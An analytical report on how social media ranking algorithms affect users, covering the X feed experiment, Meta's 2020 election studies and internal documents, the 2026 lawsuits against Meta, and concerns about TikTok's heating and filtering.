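The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on views of Zelensky runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, it moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21. If views follow a bell curve, a random person who switched to the algorithm would have about a 53% chance of being more conservative than a random person who did not. *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, who called the effects small but pointed out that they emerged after just seven weeks.

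The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one. Turning the algorithm off did not change any of the political attitudes either. The combined index barely moved, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations.

In the table, people who had just switched to the algorithm look much like those who had been using it all along. Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, asks what could happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. These figures suggest the effect may level off quickly, but they are weak evidence because the two groups differed from the start. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a degree.

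### What the algorithm promoted

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see on each tab. The researchers then used the language model Llama 3 to classify more than 260,000 posts from each feed.

| | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
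| Posts by news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The algorithmic feed tilted conservative only relative to the chronological feed. It still had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, probably because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The largest change was in posts from news organizations, which fell by more than half. All these changes happened together, so the experiment can't show whether people moved right because they saw more from conservatives or less from news organizations.

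The conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. For Republicans and Independents it rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet their opinions changed more. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that they were already more receptive to conservative messages. The sample is too small to compare the groups reliably, but if the difference is real, the algorithm mostly strengthened views people already leaned towards.

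To explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect, the researchers looked at whom people followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. There was no significant difference for liberal accounts. The accounts people follow also affect what they see in the chronological feed, so if those who had switched went back to it, they would see about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left.

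Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore loses its recommendations but keeps following the accounts it introduced them to. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested it only indirectly. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again, so we don't know whether the new opinions would have lasted. Turning the algorithm on could also have had a different effect from turning it off because the two groups were different kinds of people. Those who had rejected the default feed may want more control over what they see, and may react differently to being switched to an algorithmic one. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't change the results, but the researchers couldn't adjust for personality.

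### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Switching off the algorithm had no effect, which matches the results of a much larger project. During the 2020 US election, Meta (then called Facebook) and outside academics altered the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes many of the results. In the experiment most similar to the one on X, a team led by Andrew Guess gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and on Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly.

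Other changes to people's feeds also had little effect on attitudes:

- Removing all reshared posts cut the amount of political news people saw but not their polarization.
- *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that 23,377 users saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics, with no measurable effect on eight attitudes.
- *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on turnout, polarization or views of the candidates when researchers removed political adverts for six weeks. The samples totalled almost 63,000 people.
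- Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, removed posts by sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. None of the outcomes they measured changed.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that their findings help explain these results. The Meta experiments took something away from people who had used the platforms for years and had already chosen whom to follow, and none of them introduced people to an algorithm for the first time. Kalra's experiment in India had the same limitation. Leaving a platform altogether also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, and there is some evidence that this has a larger effect. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. A similar experiment in 2020 suggested that deactivation slightly reduced support for Trump, but this result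 missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, calculates that the feed changes in three of the Meta experiments altered affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Polarization in the United States had risen by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, he guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments detect, because they change one person's feed for a few weeks while that person's friends and relatives keep theirs. He concludes that the results are compatible with social media having caused the entire rise, but even 20 times 0.03 is only 0.6, so his multipliers don't quite support this. He doubts that social media explains most of the rise, partly because polarization began rising two decades before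 social media existed.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes the more general objection that randomized trials are poorly suited to measuring effects on a whole society. If a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts, for example, politicians may write more of them, and these will reach people in the control group too.

### Meta's emergency measures

Meta also changed its ranking during the 2020 experiments. After the November election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group in the chronological-feed experiment used Facebook's normal algorithm, so the measures changed what that group saw. The published paper did not mention them.

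In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time. Guess's team had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Suppose the chronological feed had 100 untrustworthy posts and the algorithmic feed 59. If the emergency measures removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts the algorithm would otherwise have shown, it would normally have shown 59/0.76, or about 78. That is still fewer than in the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%. This adjustment is probably too large, because the measures covered only the second half of the experiment.

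The dispute also matters for the findings on attitudes, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean algorithmic one and is therefore weaker evidence about the algorithm Facebook normally used. Science, which had published the paper, ran an editorial to draw attention to this. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the editors wanted the caveat to be more prominent than a normal letter would make it. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications on these collaborations explicitly referred to the measures, and criticizes researchers' reliance on Meta's own classifications of content.

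Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could improve its image by changing its algorithm when it knows researchers are studying it. There is no evidence that Meta introduced the measures for this reason, and it had another obvious reason in the aftermath of a disputed election. But outsiders would struggle to tell which reason a company had acted on.

The 2026 study of untrustworthy sources has the same problem. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, calls it good science in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). But he notes that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, from feeds Meta had already cleaned up. It also couldn't remove falsehoods the fact-checkers had missed.

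### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one aspect of people's algorithmic feed on X, whereas switching between feeds changes many at once. Their browser extension intercepted the feed, used a language model to find political posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and reordered the feed before the person saw it. *Science* published the final version of the paper in 2025.

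The model scored each political post on eight factors, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Before the intervention, flagged posts made up 10.6% of the average feed, close to the share on the first section's hypothetical platform, where 10 posts in 100 were hostile. The ten-day study, which 1,256 people completed in the summer of 2024, altered the treated groups' feeds for the last seven days.

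In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. Afterwards they rated the opposing party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale. In a parallel experiment, the extension added flagged posts, so participants saw 23% more of them, and their ratings fell by 2.5 points. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero. In surveys inserted into the feed, people reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, but these differences were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

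Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. The comparison makes the effect sound more durable than the evidence shows, because they took their final measurement the day after a week-long treatment.

About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, even though they had installed the extension themselves. A platform owner could evidently make a similar change without most users noticing.

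The evidence is less clear on how much engagement a company would lose by hiding hostile posts. The 2024 version of the study found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. The flagged posts also got no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts overall got more than other posts. An algorithm that optimizes for engagement might therefore promote hostile posts mainly because they are political.

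### What people click on and what they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. For each of 806 users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in the user's algorithmic feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet.

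The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier, more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents than those in the chronological feed. They made people feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. What people clicked on therefore differed from what they said they preferred, most clearly on politics.

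The researchers then ranked the tweets by whether each person wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. The amount of hostility aimed at the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for would make their feeds more pleasant without necessarily making them fairer to the people they disagree with. (With only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, there may not have been many civil posts from the other side.)

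If X's algorithm promotes hostile posts, and hostile posts make people colder towards the other party, Gauthier and colleagues should have seen affective polarization rise, but they didn't. The effect may be brief. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions to individual tweets, whereas Gauthier and colleagues asked about people's general feelings in a seven-week experiment. The algorithm's extra entertainment may also have offset some of the extra hostility.

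### An engagement ranker or a political one?

The posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. This is some evidence that the algorithm ranks posts purely for engagement, but it is weaker than it looks because chronological feeds consist of new posts, which have had less time to collect likes, and because a post may have many likes as a result of the algorithm having already shown it to many people.

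Twitter's published code is more informative. Milli and colleagues note that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking model predicted ten types of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. But X could have changed the algorithm after that without telling anyone, so the April code doesn't establish how it ranked posts in July.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, favours the engagement explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thinks the most engaging political content on X at the time happened to be conservative, and the change in attitudes may have been a by-product of competition for attention. If so, X's algorithm would resemble the click-trained feed from the first section, and the political shift would be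 emergent preference drift.

The tilt also seems to be older than Musk's ownership. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Huszár and others, which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content. Musk can't have caused that earlier tilt, but he could have increased it after buying the company, and Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects they measured depend partly on the platform owner's preferences. The experiment took place about a year before Musk publicly endorsed Trump. He is known to have intervened in X's ranking on other occasions, but nothing in the experiment links its results to an instruction from him.

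A ranker that ranked posts only by predicted engagement would treat a conservative post and a liberal post the same if their predicted engagement was equal. X could check whether its ranker does this by using its own predictions, but the researchers had only the finished feeds.

Even if nobody at X wanted to move users to the right, the company has had less excuse for not knowing about the effect since Nature published the experiment in February 2026. If the effect persists and X's managers believe it is harmful, they would be knowingly tolerating harm by leaving it in place. They may not believe it is harmful, since many people would see no harm in users becoming more concerned about inflation or crime.

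## What Meta knew about its ranking systems

Outsiders can only guess how much X's managers know about their algorithm's effect on politics. Much more is public about Meta, because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed many internal documents in 2021 and lawsuits have since revealed others. Meta's staff warned that the Facebook feed rewarded anger and that Instagram made some teenagers feel worse. Executives accepted some of the fixes they proposed and rejected others.

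### The "meaningful social interactions" change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour posts that led friends and family to interact. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) showed a less public motive. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and people were writing fewer posts of their own.

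Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and counted it in points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

The company then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The weights were the same for friendly and angry comments. Before this multiplication, a holiday photo with 100 likes and two significant comments scores 160. A post that starts an argument and gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 20 significant comments scores 20 + 100 + 600 = 720.

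The change did some of what Facebook wanted. In tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

### What staff heard from publishers and parties

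That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists still took him seriously. They described "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content" and blamed the heavy weight the ranking gave to reshares, which contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation and violent material.

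Political parties had similar complaints. In April 2019, after a research trip to the European Union, Facebook staff reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

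Parties may want to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and outside data only partly support that explanation. Stars and Stripes (2021), which carried a Washington Post investigation, describes an analysis of Polish parties' Facebook pages by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. After 2018, negative posts were more likely than before to get many shares. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the political fighting happened elsewhere.

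The parties' complaints are evidence about what politicians posted, but Facebook's researchers did not measure whether those posts changed readers' views. If the posts did change views, experiments on individual feeds would probably have missed part of the effect, because the harsher posts reached control groups too.

Emoji reactions attracted the most public attention. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* revealed that from 2017 Facebook had counted an emoji reaction as five likes. The headline is a little misleading because the same weight applied to "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad", as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out. People used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

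But a rarely used reaction can still matter if it is concentrated on the worst posts. Internal research in 2018 found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. Facebook gradually lowered the weight of an angry reaction and had cut it to zero by October 2020.

### Fixes accepted and refused

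The main dispute inside Facebook was about reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. His colleagues later focused on a part of the algorithm called downstream MSI. It raised a post's rank in someone's feed if people further down the chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on the post or share it again.

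Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, met with Zuckerberg and proposed extending the change to other subjects. She wrote in a memo about the meeting that he was open to testing the idea but didn't think the company "could go broad". She added, "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

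Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused The Wall Street Journal of quoting selectively from the leaks. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company employed a team to limit the damage. That is a reasonable defence of launching the change, but it does little to justify refusing the team's proposals. Zuckerberg argued that it would be illogical to promote anger for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. This gives him a reason not to want angry posts, but he could still have tolerated them for the comments they brought in.

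Staff had said that the ranking change was making discussion on Facebook angrier. Andy Stone, a spokesman, addressed a broader claim. He asked, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions?" and correctly answered no, since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

Some of the rejected or delayed fixes would also have had drawbacks besides lost engagement. When employees discussed research showing that extreme parties got stronger emotional responses on Facebook, one was uncomfortable with treating some legal parties as less worthy of distribution than others. Republicans already suspected Facebook of bias, and Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the reach of conservative videos. Weakening the boost for all reshares would have avoided singling out parties, though it might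 still have hurt some parties more than others.

### Groups, teenagers and a week without Facebook

Facebook also recommended groups to join. According to a May 2020 report by Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman in The Wall Street Journal, Monica Lee, a researcher at the company, told colleagues in 2016 that its recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. That figure alone doesn't show that the tools favoured extremism, because they may have accounted for the same share of joins to other groups, such as gardening groups. Some people would also have found the extremist groups by searching if Facebook hadn't recommended them. But Facebook knew it was recommending these groups. In January 2021 Zuckerberg said that the company would keep political groups out of its recommendations for the long term.

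The best-known research on Instagram came from surveys and interviews with teenagers. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to an internal presentation from March 2020, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the figure left out girls without such worries, that some of the research involved only about 40 teenagers, and that none of it was designed to establish cause. It also said that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who were struggling were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt.

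The objection about causes is sound, but it applies equally to the 11 reassuring results. A teenager may not know whether Instagram made her anxious or she opened it because she was already anxious.

Meta later tried a better method in Project Mercury, a 2020 study with the survey company Nielsen. Reuters reported on the study in November 2025, citing court filings by US school districts. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. According to the filings, one employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

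Stone said that Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and the company accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes. The participants knew they had given up Facebook, so those who expected to feel better may have said they did. But the result fits the 2018 deactivation experiment, which found that people became slightly happier as well as less polarized. Meta could also have run a better study. Ending the work weakens any claim that the company didn't know how Facebook affected its users, though it doesn't prove that Meta believed the findings.

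### What the law required in 2026

The trials of 2026 concerned compulsive use, poor mental health and sexual exploitation among young people, whereas the documents on meaningful social interactions mostly concern politics and news. None of these verdicts found that Meta had changed anyone's political views. (The September privacy verdict in New Mexico was a separate case.)

| Case | State of mind required | Result |
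|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March | Negligence; for punitive damages, malice, oppression or fraud | $6 million against Meta and YouTube |
| New Mexico jury, March | Willfulness, for civil penalties | $375 million against Meta |
| New Mexico judge, August | Under the nuisance statute, knowingly creating or maintaining the nuisance | $567 million fund and five years of restrictions |
| Multistate case, August | Varied by claim; for some children's privacy claims, actual knowledge that users were under 13 | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion |

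The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, said that a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems. Her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours before finding both companies negligent in designing or operating their platforms. The jurors also found that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm.

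Negligence requires only that the companies should have known of the risk. But the jury also awarded punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Under California law, malice can justify punitive damages. It includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety, and plaintiffs must prove it to a higher standard than negligence. The jury therefore found more than carelessness, but it did not have to find that either company wanted to hurt anyone.

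Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". That may be true, but a factor can be substantial without being the only cause. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict in June. Meta filed an appeal in July, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

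In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had willfully misled users about the safety of its products and engaged in an unconscionable trade practice (Feiner, 2026). They found 37,500 violations on each of two counts and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. This is the clearest finding of intent in the three decisions, but it concerns what Meta told the public. A company can lie about a danger without wanting it to hurt anyone, though the lie is still good evidence that the company knew about the danger.

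### New Mexico's nuisance order

In the second phase of the New Mexico case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled without a jury that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning something that harms public health or safety. MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026) quotes his reasoning that "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. On this account, Meta aimed at engagement and harmed teenagers in pursuing it. New Mexico's statute covers people who knowingly maintain a nuisance as well as those who create one, so it fits a company that keeps a harmful system running after learning of the harm.

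PPC Land (2026) lists some of the internal evidence on Meta's state of mind:

- In a June 2019 test, staff found that 26% of the people Facebook or Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers.
- In an October 2020 chat, employees wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of violating connections between adults and minors.
- In a May 2020 presentation, staff called approval and acceptance "huge rewards for teens" and linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent.
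- In an August 2022 presentation on late-night use, staff estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram each week showed behaviours associated with problematic use.

To estimate the size of the harm, the judge relied on an analysis of the state's youth survey by Zachary Ward, an expert witness. Ward calculated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. This figure depends on the assumption that social media explains the difference in mental health between heavier and lighter users, but unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use their phones more. Meta's expert criticized the analysis, but the judge found the criticism incomplete.

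He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund over five years, with $420 million of it for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan. The judge shortened it and reduced the payments because Snapchat, TikTok and other platforms had contributed to the harm. Among the restrictions on accounts of people under 18 in New Mexico are these:

- a limit of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day;
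- no push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from connected users;
- like counts hidden unless a parent agrees to show them.

The judge ordered no changes to the recommendation algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. Meta's lawyers had argued that a court can stop a factory's pollution but can't close the factory, and he adopted the comparison, treating harm to children as the pollution. He called the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational" and thought orders about ranking would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, quotes his view that features used across the industry are a matter for legislatures or executive agencies. He also refused to appoint a child safety monitor. Meta had already said it would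 appeal the jury's verdict, and an appeal can suspend the five-year period if the company posts a bond.

### The multistate settlement

Meta settled the largest case before a jury could decide it. Twenty-nine states sued the company in 2023, alleging that it deliberately designed features to addict children, hid the risks and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the evidence on deception, harmful design and Meta's knowledge of underage users was disputed enough to need a trial. The first trial, covering four of the states, opened in Oakland in August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profits before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

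On 26 August, about a week into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. About $5.3 billion of that depends on two other companies accepting similar terms, according to Route Fifty's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026), so about $11.8 billion is unconditional. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Florida's attorney general did not join the multistate deal because he thought it was too weak, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Gonzalez Rogers approved the multistate deal the day it was reached, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

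Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish what the company knew or intended. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta must offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalized, which goes further than the New Mexico order. The settlement also sets a general limit of two hours a day across both platforms and requires an independent auditor. Most of the obligations last ten years. Individuals and school districts can still sue, and thousands of similar cases were pending in July.

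### Can design be separated from speech?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over the platforms' design. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that design can't be separated from content in this way. He imagines an Instagram that keeps its infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations but shows only videos of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted, he says, so the harm must come from the content. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who regards choices about how to present posts as editorial decisions. If courts can call them design, any forum, search engine or small website that sorts its content could face similar lawsuits.

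Masnick shows that harmful design needs interesting content to deliver, but design can still add to the harm. A teenager is more likely to lose sleep because of a friend's photo if a notification announces it at 2 a.m. than if she finds it after school. His argument is much stronger against rules on ranking, because a company that ranks posts is deciding which speech people see. A court order telling Facebook to give less weight to posts that provoke angry comments, for example, would be hard to describe as unrelated to content.

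Judges disagree about how far the First Amendment protects ranking algorithms. The day before Biedscheid declined to order changes to the algorithm, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. The First Amendment doesn't bind the European Commission, which had already announced in July its preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram break EU law through addictive design, including their recommender systems.

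### When a side effect becomes a choice

The documents suggest that Facebook became more culpable on the Model Penal Code's scale while its basic formula stayed in place. When the formula launched in January 2018, nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted angrier politics, and James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. That lack of understanding was negligent if a competent team would have tested for the problem. By April 2019 staff had put the warnings in writing. Executives who read them and kept the formula consciously took a risk, which was reckless if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

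When Zuckerberg made his decision in April 2020, he came closer to knowing its effects, at least on false content. Tests on civic and health posts had shown that weakening the boost reduced false content, so he had good reason to expect that keeping the boost on other posts would let more of it spread. He had no comparable evidence about effects on readers' political views.

An unintended effect becomes a choice when someone with the power to change the system knows about the effect, has a workable alternative and keeps the system anyway. If the only way to avoid some false posts had been to close Facebook, keeping it open would be little evidence that Zuckerberg accepted them. But his staff had offered him a smaller change, and the stated reason for not launching it was that it might reduce engagement. He chose to keep that engagement and accept the false posts that came with it.

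Does that make the drift manipulation? Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher, thought that for moral and legal purposes we should count all foreseen consequences as intended. Many people's intuitions are similar when the consequences are bad. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a chairman who doesn't care about the environment and approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will do environmental harm. Asked whether he harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes. When the programme would help the environment and the chairman was equally indifferent, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

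Knobe's result suggests that people partly use "intentionally" to assign blame, but foreseeing an effect is still different from aiming at it. A dentist knows that the drill will hurt but would gladly use a painless one, and Zuckerberg would presumably have been happy with a formula that produced just as many comments and no outrage. An owner who wanted voters to be angry would not want that formula. By Baron's standard, Facebook's recklessness could make its pursuit of comments manipulative, but any change in readers' politics remains a side effect. "Knowing tolerance" is a better name for how Facebook treated that side effect, and it can be as blameworthy as some deliberate manipulation.

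The defence is weaker for teenagers who can't put Instagram down. Facebook could, in principle, reduce anger without losing comments, but it can't end compulsive scrolling without losing the hours teenagers spend on it. Staff linked fewer notifications to less time spent, so notifications were one way the company got the use it wanted. A team that keeps sending them wants teenagers to keep coming back, though it may not want anyone to lose sleep or become depressed, and some teenagers come back partly because they can't stop.

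## TikTok and the power of whoever controls the algorithm

While the disputes over Meta concern effects its ranking has already had, American officials worried more about what TikTok's ranking could do in future, because its owner at the time, ByteDance, has to obey Chinese law. In 2024 Congress told ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or lose access to the American market, and in January 2026 a group of investors led by American companies took over. Either set of owners could have skewed the feed, but the government never had specific intelligence that China had used TikTok to manipulate Americans, and an early study found no sign that the new owners had censored political posts.

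### One video fewer

A formula that ranks videos to keep people watching can also rank them for other purposes, so whoever controls it could use it to steer viewers. This power is unusually large on TikTok because about 170 million Americans use the app, and its main screen, the "For You" page, plays one recommended video after another.

Suppose a viewer watches 200 videos a day, four of which mention Taiwan. An engineer lowers the weight on that subject, and the four become three. The change takes almost no effort, and the viewer is unlikely to miss one video in 200. Comparing feeds with a friend wouldn't reveal the change, because everyone's feed is different.

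An auditor could in principle detect the change. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 2% to 1.5%, the auditor would need about 11,000 videos from before the change and as many from after it. The auditor would also have to guess the subject in advance and rule out the possibility that creators had lost interest in Taiwan.

Outsiders can take years to learn of a change. In 2021 TikTok tested a feature that stopped the feed from showing too many videos of one kind, because some videos are risky to watch in large numbers, even if each is harmless on its own. Five years later, two US senators were questioning the company about the test and accusing it of withholding the feature from some users to measure the effect on engagement, according to 24matins' *Le Sénat américain enquête sur les tests de sécurité de TikTok* (2026). A teenager who died by suicide was reportedly in the test (Bell,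 *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment*, 2026). That doesn't show that the missing feature contributed to the death, and the alleged purpose was to measure engagement, not to change anyone's views.

### Heating and filtering

The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that heard TikTok's challenge to the law, described four ways in which the company controls what people see:

- Ranking models score candidate videos by how much they are likely to appeal to each user.
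- Software and human moderators remove videos that break the rules.
- Staff promote videos of their choice, which is known as "heating".
- A set of rules limits the spread of certain videos, which is known as "filtering".

Heating is the simplest way to steer the feed, because it doesn't require anyone to alter the ranking models. According to an internal document obtained by Forbes, heated videos accounted for 1% to 2% of daily views (Deseret News, *TikTok employees can control what goes viral through heating button*). TikTok replied that only a few US staff could approve promotions in the United States, and that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of videos in people's feeds (eMarketer, *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn’t as algorithmically driven*, 2023).

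These figures differ by a factor of at least 500. Part of the gap may arise because one is based on views and the other on videos, and because TikTok's figure seems to cover only the United States. Even the lower figure could matter at TikTok's scale. Videos by American users drew more than 13 trillion views in 2023, and 0.002% of that is 260 million.

### The case for a forced sale

The government justified the 2024 law by saying that China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans and to covertly manipulate what they watched. On manipulation, officials argued that ByteDance would try to comply if Beijing asked it to promote or bury videos in the United States. Chinese law requires the company to assist the state's intelligence work. A Communist Party committee inside ByteDance included at least 138 employees in Beijing, some of them senior managers. Officials also said that ByteDance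 and TikTok had already censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands.

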